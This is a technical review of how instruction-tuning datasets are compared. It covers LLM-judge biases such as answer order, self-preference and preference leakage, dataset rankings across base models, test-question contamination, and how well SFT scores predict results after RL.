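Before DPO, Arena-Hard ranks the three datasets in the opposite order to the tests of safety and following instructions, though errors of about 3.5 points on following instructions leave part of that order uncertain. A developer who chose Magpie for its Arena-Hard score would have got the least safe of the three SFT models. Arena-Hard was unlikely to reveal this, because most of its requests are harmless technical problems. DPO more than doubled Magpie's Arena-Hard score but lowered its world knowledge score by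 1.8 points, well beyond the margin of error of 0.5. Three datasets are too few to establish a general rule.

Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the human votes in Chatbot Arena, but only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. The human votes had a correlation of only 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench. Some of the gap between judged scores and tests with known answers therefore comes from preferences that the judge shares with human voters.

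Li and colleagues' style control deals with part of this criticism. It reduces the correlation between a model's Arena-Hard score and the average length of its answers from 0.36 to 0.19, but it can't correct for a judge that overlooks a false statement. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues warn against applying their results to every judged benchmark, because they tested only Arena-Hard.

### Verdicts that don't follow the criteria

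Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked at individual verdicts instead of model averages. Four judges again scored Arena-Hard answers on the five criteria and overall. The researchers then tried to predict each overall score from the judge's own criterion scores with a regression:

overall = b₀ + b₁·correctness + b₂·completeness + b₃·safety + b₄·conciseness + b₅·style + error

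A second version also included squares and products of the criterion scores. The table gives the share of variation in the overall scores that neither version could explain, which should be small if a judge weighs the criteria consistently.

| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60% |
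| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

The criteria also overlapped heavily. When the judges ranked models by each criterion, most pairs of rankings had a correlation above 0.93, so a judge's "correctness" score adds little information to its "style" score. Conciseness overlapped less with the other criteria, but it had little influence on the overall verdicts.

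Arena-Hard's final scores looked much tidier, with the five criteria explaining 99.8% of the variation in them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry step, which turns verdicts into win rates, hides the uncertainty in those verdicts. They are right that this step forces models into a single order. Arena-Hard compares each model only with the reference model, so it can't show when the lower-ranked of two models would win a direct contest.

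But the tidiness isn't in itself a sign of trouble, because averaging over 500 requests shrinks random errors by a factor of about 22, so noisy verdicts can still give a stable ranking. Averaging doesn't remove errors that always favour the same kind of answer, which makes them more dangerous. The judges here were small or old, and none was GPT-4 Turbo, Arena-Hard's original judge. The experiment gives good reason to distrust such judges' separate scores for correctness and style, but it doesn't show that Arena-Hard's overall ranking is mostly noise.

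### Answer order and repeated judging

Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.3 for GPT-4.1, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen3-8B. Models with similar names can therefore differ greatly as judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B also gave almost identical verdicts when they judged the same pairs again, so a judge can be consistent and still be biased by the order of the answers.

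If the judge sees both orders, as on Arena-Hard, or a random one, as on AlpacaEval, order bias shrinks the gaps between datasets without favouring any of them. Suppose order alone decides a fifth of the comparisons, and each model wins half of those. A model that would win 20% without order bias then wins 26%, and one that would win 30% wins 34%, so the ten-point gap becomes eight.

Judges can also change their verdicts when they repeat the same work. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that an average of 13.6% of verdicts flipped at a temperature of 1.0, and it warns that this could reverse rankings on a benchmark of 100 questions. But on 500 requests, flips at that rate would typically move a win rate by one to one and a half points, because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel. Repeated judging reduces the effect.

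Scores for single answers are also noisy. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates how large a difference must be to stand out from the noise when judges score answers from 0 to 5. The threshold was between 0.41 and 1.24 points, depending on the test questions, while the median improvement in the published papers it examined was 0.28. All 17 of the MT-Bench improvements it examined were below that benchmark's threshold. The paper attributes this to scoring answers one at a time and recommends asking judges which of two answers is better. WildBench's WB-Score rates single answers and its WB-Reward compares two, so WB-Reward may be the safer choice for datasets with similar scores.

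### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognise their own text, and those that recognised it best also favoured it most. The size and direction of the bias vary between judges. On Arena-Hard, *UDA* (2025) found that some models rated their own answers up to 90% higher than other judges did, while others rated their own as much as 38% lower.

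Li and colleagues compared the ranking produced by Arena-Hard's default judge, GPT-4 Turbo, with human votes. The judge placed five OpenAI models an average of 0.6 places too high and four Claude models an average of one place too low. (The paper gives 0.8 for Claude, apparently because it divides the total for four models by five.) This bias is small, but it matters more when models are close together.

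In dataset comparisons, the judge is rarely one of the fine-tuned models, but on AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with its own reference answers. Self-preference would lower every fine-tuned model's win rate, which would do little harm to the ranking if the effect were equal for all of them. The effect may be unequal, because a model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's answers will write more like the judge than the other models do.

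### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied this indirect form of the bias. Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours a model because that model learned from data written by the judge or by a related model. This can happen even if the judge sees none of its own text, because the model it is scoring has picked up its habits.

In one study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct each answered the same 30,000 requests from UltraFeedback. The study then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B separately on each set of answers and compared the resulting models in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. The three models that wrote the answers also served as the judges.

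Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the model trained on generator i's answers. The average over the two judges is

AVG(i, j) = [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)] / 2

and the preference leakage score is

PLS(i, j) = ½ · { [WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)] / AVG(j, i) }

The score is positive if, on average, each judge rates the model trained on its own generator's answers higher than the other judge does. On AlpacaEval, for example, GPT-4o gave the Mistral model trained on its answers a win rate of 55.1% against the one trained on Gemini's. Gemini gave the GPT-4o-trained model 36.8%. The average is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 9.15 points above that, or 19.9% in relative terms. The same calculation for the Gemini-trained model gives 16.9%, and the score is the mean of the two, 18.4%. When two models are about evenly matched, the score is roughly the number of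 points by which a model's win rate changes when one judge replaces the other.

The table gives the scores in percent, including later tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Generators, also the judges | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-14B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7 | 18.4 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
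| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 12.2 | 8.6 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| Gemini and Claude | 16.5 | 7.1 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama and Claude | −4.4 | −2.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

The effect is large for some pairs and absent for others. A positive score doesn't show which of the two judges is biased, so Li, Sun and colleagues had three people compare answers to 100 AlpacaEval requests. Relative to the human verdicts, Gemini favoured its own model most, GPT-4o less, and Llama least. A score near zero doesn't rule out bias, because two judges with the same bias would also agree.

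Leakage weakens as the generator and the judge become less closely related. For the Mistral models trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers, the leakage score averaged 23.6% over the two benchmarks when the generators also judged. It fell to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged instead, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The 8.9% figure is the most relevant to datasets of GPT-4o answers scored by AlpacaEval 2's original judge. Training with DPO on the generators' preferences, instead of SFT on their answers, also reduced the score, to 5.2%.

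The judges couldn't reliably tell which answers came from models trained on their own data, so recognition probably isn't the cause of the leakage. A small classifier trained to tell the three fine-tuned models apart succeeded 82% of the time, which suggests that each had learned a distinct way of writing. Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove particular features but keep the meaning. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style and to 9.8% without the original formatting. About half of the leakage between these two therefore seems to come from surface features.

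The bias doesn't explain Magpie's lead over the older datasets. Llama models wrote Magpie's answers, while OpenAI models wrote the answers in most of the older datasets, so leakage with GPT-4 Turbo as judge would have helped the older datasets. The bias is more likely to have affected the results for Instruct-SkillMix, where GPT-4 Turbo was both generator and judge, and PiKa, where GPT-4o was both. PiKa's closest rival is Magpie-Pro, whose answers came from Llama, and leakage between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero in these tests. That makes bias a somewhat less likely explanation for PiKa's results, though GPT-4o and Llama may both rate PiKa's style highly.

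### GPT-4 and GPT-4o as response generators

Two studies seem to disagree about how well GPT-4's answers work as training data. In the twenty-generator study, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers gave the worst results of seven generators. In AgoraBench, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers gave the best results of six generators. Both studies used judges from the GPT-4 family.

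The two studies compare different sets of models, but both include Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In Xu and colleagues' test, training on its answers gave an LC of 9.5%, compared with 6.6% for GPT-4's. In AgoraBench, its answers to Magpie's instructions recovered only 4.5% of the gap to Meta's chat version, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4o's. Because the same Llama model was in both comparisons, weaker competition can't fully explain why GPT-4o did better against it than GPT-4 did.

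Leakage can't explain GPT-4's last place, because it should have raised GPT-4's score. It could have helped GPT-4o, but then it should also have helped GPT-4o mini, which recovered only 13.7% of the gap, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 12.7%. Leakage between GPT-4o and Llama was also near zero, so it is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's large lead.

Answer length probably played a part. On Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues list averages of 423 and 354 tokens per answer for the two 2023 versions of GPT-4, against 628 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 696 for GPT-4o. A base model trained on the older GPT-4's answers would therefore tend to write short ones. AlpacaEval's length correction barely raised the score of Xu and colleagues' GPT-4-trained model, but the correction is unreliable when answers are consistently short. However, the GPT-4 Turbo answers in that model's training data would have been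 longer.

The base models also differed in size, with four billion parameters in Xu and colleagues' test and eight billion in AgoraBench. The smaller model still did best with answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so the generator's strength can't have been the problem. The smaller model may still have been a poor fit for GPT-4's writing style.

The most likely explanation is that "GPT-4" and "GPT-4o" are very different models. In Li and colleagues' table, GPT-4o wins 79.2% of its comparisons with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 wins 37.9%. GPT-4o's longer answers account for part of that difference. An experimenter could settle the question by having both models answer the same requests, fine-tuning both base models on each set of answers, and using a judge from an unrelated model family.

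### The case for judges

Judges can score requests that have no single correct answer, such as those for a melody or a lesson plan. Tests with known answers leave out most of these requests and can be expensive to build. Li and colleagues note that the 500 expert questions in GPQA, a science test, cost over $120,000 to collect. They estimate that selecting Arena-Hard's requests cost about $500 and that scoring a model costs $20.

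Judges also agree with people fairly well. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the 21 judges matched human verdicts on MT-Bench in 79% to 85% of comparisons, leaving out those that people called a tie. The researchers consider this figure misleading, because two judges can agree by luck, and prefer Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judges' kappas were between 0.38 and 0.51. The correction for chance doesn't fully explain these low values, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would still give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.70. The kappas probably also include ties, on which judges and people often differ.

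People don't agree perfectly with one another or with themselves, either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that language-model judges were more consistent with themselves than human experts were, and far more consistent than crowd workers.

The clearest gains from newer judges are in spotting errors. The table shows how often some of Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with people on MT-Bench and how often they picked the correct answer on JudgeBench.

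| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83% | 67% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | December 2024 | 84% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 79% | 70% |

Judges' agreement with people barely changed over two years, while the best judges went from missing a third of the errors to missing about one in 25. A judge can therefore correlate highly with human votes without checking facts, as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct does. A newer judge isn't necessarily much better at catching errors either, since GPT-5.4 mini did little better than GPT-4o. The strongest 2026 judges would probably penalize the false statements in Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues' edited answers more heavily than GPT-4o mini did.

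Giving judges more detailed instructions has less certain benefits. WildBench's checklists improved its correlation with human votes by only 0.02. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers as right or wrong. Detailed prompts made the judges up to 28.9 percentage points less lenient, and changing the model shifted leniency by up to 56.1 points, but accuracy rarely changed much. A stricter judge lowers every model's marks, which matters mainly when a researcher compares scores from papers that used different judges or prompts.

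A panel of judges can reduce the influence of any one judge's preferences. On Arena-Hard, combining the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro raised the correlation with human votes to 0.97, slightly higher than either judge alone. It also largely removed GPT-4 Turbo's bias towards OpenAI's models. The judges should come from different companies, because *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same one. Several judges from one family would mostly make the same errors, including any preference for models trained on that family's answers.

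Human verdicts on a small sample can correct some of the remaining bias. *Noisy but Valid* uses such a sample to estimate how often a judge wrongly passes or fails an answer, then allows for those errors in a much larger set of automatic verdicts. Li, Sun and colleagues tried a similar approach against leakage, using human-labelled comparisons between GPT-4's answers and those of models trained on its data. Adjusting the judge's verdicts using similar labelled cases cut their measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3, while warning the judge to be impartial did not help.

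## Surveys across many datasets, base models and tests

Most of the rankings so far use one kind of test, a judged win rate, and one base model, usually Llama-3-8B. A developer who has a different base model or needs a model that can do arithmetic can use such a ranking only if the datasets stay in roughly the same order when the base model or test changes. Several teams have checked this by fine-tuning many models and scoring them on tests with known answers.

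### Magpie on tests with known answers

Magpie reports seven such tests on Llama-3-8B models, each fine-tuned on Magpie data or one of eight rival datasets. The table shows three of the tests beside the LC win rate. GSM8K tests school mathematics, MMLU tests factual knowledge, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can choose which of two words fits a gap in a sentence.

| Training data | LC | GSM8K | MMLU | WinoGrande |
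|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 25.08 | 47.92 | 64.25 | 73.32 |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | 22.66 | 52.24 | 64.45 | 72.38 |
| WildChat | 14.62 | 48.75 | 65.95 | 75.30 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 12.89 | 67.02 | 65.70 | 76.09 |
| OpenHermes 1 | 9.94 | 47.16 | 65.42 | 75.61 |
| Tulu V2 Mix | 9.91 | 58.07 | 66.34 | 76.16 |
| ShareGPT | 9.73 | 48.67 | 66.03 | 74.03 |
| GenQA | 9.05 | 43.14 | 63.45 | 74.03 |
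| Evol-Instruct | 8.52 | 42.91 | 65.62 | 76.16 |
| UltraChat | 8.29 | 50.57 | 65.23 | 75.53 |
| Official Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92 | 71.72 | 67.82 | 72.14 |

OpenHermes 2.5 scores 12 points lower than filtered Magpie-Pro on LC but 19 points higher on GSM8K. The sampling error on GSM8K is only about 1.4 points, which is too small to explain the reversal.

The Spearman correlation compares the two rankings as a whole. For n datasets, let d be the difference between a dataset's places in the two rankings. Then

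ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Opposite rankings give a ρ of −1. Filtered Magpie-Pro ranks first of the ten datasets on LC and seventh on GSM8K, so it adds 6², or 36, to the sum of squared rank differences. The sum over all ten is 114, so ρ is 1 − 684/990, or 0.31. The same calculation gives −0.09 for LC and MMLU and about −0.5 for LC and WinoGrande. In this table, the win rate predicts the other scores poorly.

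Some of the disagreement matters little. The MMLU scores lie within three points of one another, and the official chat model has the lowest WinoGrande score, so a low WinoGrande score isn't a sign of a bad dataset. The mathematics gap is more serious. Magpie's developers attribute it to the small share of reasoning tasks in their data, and they tested this by adding 150,000 Magpie instructions on mathematics, code and reasoning. The GSM8K score rose from 47.92 to 63.08. The weakness therefore came mostly from the choice of topics, which a developer can change without giving up the method.

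They also fine-tuned three small Qwen base models on filtered Magpie-Pro. The models' length-controlled win rates were 3.5%, 9.1% and 15.1%, compared with 3.9%, 5.9% and 14.8% for Alibaba's own chat versions. Magpie evidently works on Qwen models too, but the comparison included no other datasets, so it doesn't show whether Magpie would still come first there.

### OpenDataArena's rankings on two Qwen models

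*OpenDataArena* is the largest of these surveys. By December 2025, its team had fine-tuned models on more than 120 datasets in over 600 training runs, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B as base models. The team scores each model on 22 tests: nine in mathematics, four in programming, four of general ability, and five in reasoning, which it seems to report as science. The general tests are DROP (reading), AGIEval (exam questions), MMLU-Pro and IFEval. None of the 22 tests measures a win rate decided by a judge. Language models check many of the answers, but they do so by comparing each one with a known solution rather than by choosing the better of two answers.

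The team ranked 23 datasets on Qwen2.5 and again on Qwen3. The rankings had these Spearman correlations:

| Tests | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.902 |
| Science | 0.354 |
| Code | 0.281 |
| General | −0.323 |
| All | 0.440 |

Datasets that are good for one model in mathematics are also good for the other, but their ranking on general ability partly reverses between the two models. The team attributes this to saturation, since Qwen3 may already have learned what the general datasets teach, so more training on them adds little or does harm.

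The negative figure is weak evidence for this. With 23 datasets, unrelated rankings often produce correlations between about −0.4 and 0.4, so only the figures for mathematics and for all tests clearly differ from zero. The datasets also aren't fully independent, since they include two versions of LIMO, two AM-Thinking sets, two Magpie reasoning sets, and both the Tulu 3 mixture and one of its components.

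The training settings suggest another explanation. On Qwen2.5, the team used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for ordinary datasets and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for datasets of long step-by-step reasoning. It lists only the higher rate for Qwen3. If it used that rate for every dataset, it trained Qwen3 on the ordinary ones at ten times the rate it used for Qwen2.5. A low learning rate changes a model less, so it tends to preserve existing abilities. The datasets that moved furthest fit this explanation.

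| Dataset | Kind of answers | General, Qwen2.5 | General, Qwen3 | Mathematics, Qwen2.5 | Mathematics, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-gpt-4o | ordinary | 1 | 20 | 12 | 17 |
| Tulu 3 personas | ordinary | 3 | 22 | 13 | 20 |
| Magpie-Reasoning-v1 | ordinary | 4 | 19 | 21 | 23 |
| AM-Thinking-Math | long reasoning | 13 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Light-R1-SFT | long reasoning | 17 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AM-Thinking-Code | long reasoning | 22 | 4 | 9 | 7 |

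On Qwen3, the reasoning datasets took the ordinary datasets' places in the ranking. Either saturation or the difference in learning rates could explain this, and training Qwen3 on the ordinary datasets at the lower rate would help to separate the two. The team also sampled Qwen3's answers at a temperature of 0.6 but used greedy decoding for Qwen2.5. Its claim that the dataset is the only variable therefore holds for datasets that share a recipe, but not for the whole table.

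The choice of datasets can also weaken a correlation. The team kept only datasets that ranked near the top in its performance analysis. Removing the weak datasets removes the easy distinctions, so small errors can change the order of the rest. This effect appears even in the mathematics ranking, where the correlation between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 is 0.94 among the ten datasets that rank highest on Qwen2.5 but 0.36 among the next ten. The general scores are also closer together than the mathematics scores, so errors can change their order more easily.

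The best mathematics data seems to suit other model families as well. The full AM-Thinking dataset came first in mathematics on both Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, where it raised the average score by 37.7 points to 77.4 and by 58.5 points to 74.5. These final scores were much closer together than the base models' scores.

These results don't establish how win rates would transfer. The general tests measure reading, knowledge and the ability to follow constraints, while a judge also rewards completeness and style. On Qwen2.5, the average mathematics score from newly released datasets rose from about 35 in 2023 to about 56 in late 2025, while the general score stayed roughly level. Llama-3-8B's win rates in the judged comparisons, however, rose severalfold as newer datasets appeared.

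### Gain per example and length of answers

*OpenDataArena* also measures how much a dataset improves a model for its size:

data efficiency = (score after SFT − score of the base model) / number of examples

This ratio favours tiny datasets almost automatically. LIMO has 817 examples and AM-Thinking-Math has 558,000, or 683 times as many. If LIMO raised a score by just 0.2 points, AM-Thinking-Math would have to raise it by 137 points to be equally efficient, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. The ratio also ignores the length of the examples. Answers in OpenThoughts3 average more than 14,000 tokens, so training on one takes far more computation than training on a typical chat answer.

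The team doesn't recommend choosing the most efficient dataset. LIMO lowered Llama-3.1's mathematics score, and large, carefully selected datasets gave the best results. A stronger base model may be able to learn from a few hundred examples that a weaker one can't use.

Answer length was a good predictor of a dataset's value in mathematics. On Qwen2.5, a dataset's average answer length correlated at 0.81 with its mathematics score, 0.40 with its overall score and −0.29 with its programming score. A judge's preference for long answers can't explain the mathematics correlation, because the mathematics tests only count correct solutions. The team's explanation is that long answers show the model intermediate steps. But the datasets with the longest answers also tend to be recent ones whose answers come from strong reasoning models, so part of the correlation may be due to those models rather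 than to length.

Ratings of the instructions alone predicted scores poorly. Complex instructions did not reliably lead to better scores, and the clarity of the instructions had a correlation of −0.51 with the mathematics score. Ratings that took the answers into account predicted scores better, which agrees with the PiKa experiment, in which difficult instructions helped only when GPT-4o answered them. One rating, the estimated chance that an instruction requires step-by-step thought, had a correlation of 0.54 with the programming score and −0.69 with the mathematics score. There is no obvious reason such instructions would harm a model's mathematics, so the negative correlation probably reflects some other difference between the datasets.

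### Tulu 3, SmolTalk and TuluTalk

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) compared fewer datasets in more detail in *Fixing It in Post*. Tulu 3's SFT mixture has about 940,000 examples, of which 95% are single exchanges and over a third concern mathematics. SmolTalk has about 1.1 million, of which 70% are longer conversations. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B on each mixture and on Orca-AgentInstruct, then scored the resulting models on 14 tests with known answers.

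Djuhera and colleagues also built their own mixture, TuluTalk. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rate the examples in Tulu 3 and SmolTalk, using prompts adapted from Magpie's. In a trial on a tenth of the data, they kept only examples with an instruction rated "excellent" and a highly rated answer. This removed many requests for information, whose share fell to 12%, compared with 20% in SmolTalk and 25% in Tulu 3. Llama fine-tuned on this selection did worse on IFEval and on HumanEval, a programming test, than when fine-tuned on either source. They then relaxed the thresholds to bring back 3,000 examples from the underrepresented categories, which raised Llama's GSM8K score by 2.8 points and its HumanEval score by 2.5. The full TuluTalk, made in the same way, has 808,000 examples.

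| Training data | Average, Llama | Average, SmolLM2 | IFEval, Llama | IFEval, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 41.7 | 31.1 | 12.5 | 23.9 |
| Orca-AgentInstruct | 47.7 | 32.4 | 57.7 | 35.2 |
| Tulu 3 | 50.3 | 35.2 | 74.1 | 60.3 |
| SmolTalk | 51.4 | 35.5 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
| TuluTalk | 51.6 | 35.9 | 74.8 | 60.9 |

The four datasets had the same order by average score on both base models. SmolTalk also led Tulu 3 on both when Djuhera and colleagues trained on samples of 100,000 examples. This agreement is encouraging, but an average over 14 tests can hide reversals on individual tests. On IFEval, SmolTalk was slightly ahead of Tulu 3 on Llama but more than three points behind on SmolLM2. On MMLU, Orca-AgentInstruct had the lowest score of the four on Llama and the highest on SmolLM2. A developer who cares about programming would prefer Tulu 3 to SmolTalk on Llama despite its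 lower average, because it scored 58.5 on HumanEval and SmolTalk scored 54.5.

TuluTalk's lead over SmolTalk on Llama is only 0.24 points. In the trial, the SmolTalk sample scored slightly higher than TuluTalk on both base models, though it was somewhat larger. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, random samples from one dataset differed by as much as 2.4 points on average, so these results don't establish that TuluTalk is better. However, it does match SmolTalk with 27% fewer examples. A random selection of the same size from the two sources would show how much the ratings contributed.

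### Ten datasets on many base models

Two or three base models are too few to show how often a ranking changes. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) used twelve base models in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, developed mainly for English, Chinese or Japanese, and trained 1,070 models in all. For the main comparison, they took 1,000 English examples from each of ten datasets to keep the number of examples equal. They report results for ten of the base models on twelve tests, including AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, which both use a judge.

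Some patterns held widely. Alpaca and UltraChat improved most scores on most models, and the mathematics datasets improved mathematics scores. FLAN, a collection of older academic tasks, lowered most scores. LIMA's carefully selected examples did not clearly beat equal numbers of examples from Alpaca and UltraChat. This counts against the usual interpretation of LIMA, because earlier comparisons used larger datasets from other sources.

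Harada and colleagues calculated two sets of correlations for each base model to see what changed between models. The first showed which tests improved together when the dataset changed. These patterns were similar across models. For example, a dataset that raised one mathematics score usually raised the other. The second showed which datasets had similar effects across the tests, and these patterns varied significantly more. Two datasets could have similar effects on one base model and opposite effects on another, so a developer who switches models can't assume that datasets that behaved alike before will still do so.

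The differences between models were not overwhelming, though. Harada and colleagues analyzed all the gains and losses with principal component analysis, which looks for a few common patterns behind many numbers. About five patterns accounted for more than 90% of the variation. Models from the same family also responded alike, so a ranking from Llama-3 is probably a better guide to another Llama-3 model than to a Qwen model.

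A dataset's perplexity under the base model was the best predictor of its effect, ahead of answer length and similarity to the test questions. Datasets with low perplexity, to which the base model already assigned high probability, usually helped more. Perplexity was a weak predictor in the twenty-generator study, possibly because nineteen chat models' answers to the same instructions look fairly similar. The datasets here differ much more in kind, and include FLAN, whose terse answers look quite unlike ordinary text.

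In additional runs on three of the base models, 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over 1,000. This supports the earlier evidence that dataset size alone explains little, at least for models of about seven billion parameters. In *OpenDataArena*, by contrast, the large reasoning datasets did best, but they differ from LIMA or Alpaca in much more than size.

### Test questions in the training data

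A dataset that contains a test's questions can raise a model's score on that test without improving the model otherwise. This would probably happen with every base model, so a ranking of datasets that holds across base models isn't necessarily a ranking of quality. *OpenDataArena* found two clear cases. Big-Math-RL-Verified includes questions from Omni-MATH, and DeepCoder-Preview includes LiveCodeBench v5. Both tests are among the 22 that *OpenDataArena* uses for its own rankings.

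A follow-up, *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026), tracked where such questions spread. It started from 83 widely used datasets. Language models read each dataset's documentation, code repository and paper, and listed the sources its makers had used. The models then did the same for each source, and people checked the uncertain links. The resulting family tree has 430 datasets and 971 links.

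The researchers found leaks from five tests in 19 datasets. DeepScaleR-Preview contained 79% of Omni-MATH's questions, and Big-Math-RL-Verified contained 58%. Caco-1.3M contained 38%, inherited from those two datasets, although its makers never added Omni-MATH directly. The five tests also include TruthfulQA, one of the seven tests in the Magpie paper.

The tree also showed that 46% of the examples in open-instruct-v1 were redundant, because its makers had combined a dataset with another that already contained it. Such overlaps make it harder to tell how many distinct datasets a survey has compared.

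This method can find a link even when someone has rewritten the questions, whereas a search for matching text often fails. But it depends on dataset makers documenting their sources honestly and completely, so Li, Shang and colleagues can't trace a source that the makers don't mention.

Developers can also leak test questions into training data by accident. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a case with GPQA, the test of expert science questions. The developers meant to add paraphrased training questions from 25 tests. GPQA has no training questions, but the site that hosts it labels its only set of questions "train" by default, so the test itself went into the training data. The developers tracked test scores throughout this stage of training but didn't notice the leak, because the scores rose slowly, as they would with real progress. They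 now check each set against the test's original publication and search the final training data for overlapping text.

Leaked questions probably distort scores less on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard, whose questions have no single correct answer to memorise. A model could still learn a strong model's answers to those questions. Magpie had too few close matches with test questions to explain its lead.

### Familiarity with a test

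Even without a leak, a dataset can teach a model how to take a test. A model that can solve a problem may still lose marks because it continues the question, stops too late or puts its answer in the wrong form. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to remove this advantage by making every model familiar with the test before scoring.

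The method uses RL in two steps. The first trains the model on a single question with a known answer, which shows it the expected format. The second trains it on the test questions without giving it the answers. The model attempts each question several times and gets a reward for each attempt that matches its most common answer.

Wang and Heckel had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning, practise on the test questions. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by 27 points on average. After the practice, the lead almost disappeared. When the models practised on only half of a test, their scores on the other half were nearly as high, which suggests that seeing the test questions gave them little unfair advantage.

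SFT may still teach more than format, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a much stronger model's reasoning, kept its lead. Many of the other versions had undergone RL, so the result isn't enough to judge instruction datasets. A developer who wants to deploy a model without further training also benefits from the model's familiarity with the task, whatever its source.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on dataset rankings, they fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples from each of four sources. The scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems, differed by more than 16 points. On a leaderboard, this would look like a large difference in data quality. Giving all four models the same practice and then measuring the gap again would show how much of the original gap came from familiarity.

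### From the SFT score to the finished model

A developer who plans to continue with RL also needs the ranking to hold after RL. Kang and colleagues tested this in mathematics. In one set of runs, they varied the amount of data and the number of passes. In the other, which is closer to a dataset comparison, they kept the recipe fixed and varied the examples, choosing the shortest solutions, the longest, random ones or mixtures.

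They compared the accuracy after SFT with Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes n attempts and c are correct, the estimate for k attempts is

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With four attempts and one correct, for example, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. The table gives each predictor's Spearman correlation with the result after RL.

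| Model | What varied | Accuracy after SFT | Pass@64 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | amount and passes | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | amount and passes | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | examples | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | examples | 0.70 | 0.98 |

With a correlation of 0.70, the better of two models after SFT is also the better one after RL about three times out of four. That is good enough to discard poor datasets, but not to choose between datasets with similar scores. Pass@64 is a better predictor because RL strengthens solutions that the model already finds occasionally, and RL has nothing to reward on a problem the model never solves.

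The loss on held-out examples, which also predicted RL results well, is useful for choosing the number of passes over one dataset, but not for comparing datasets. Each dataset has its own held-out examples, and a dataset with plain, predictable answers will have a lower loss regardless of what a model learns from it.

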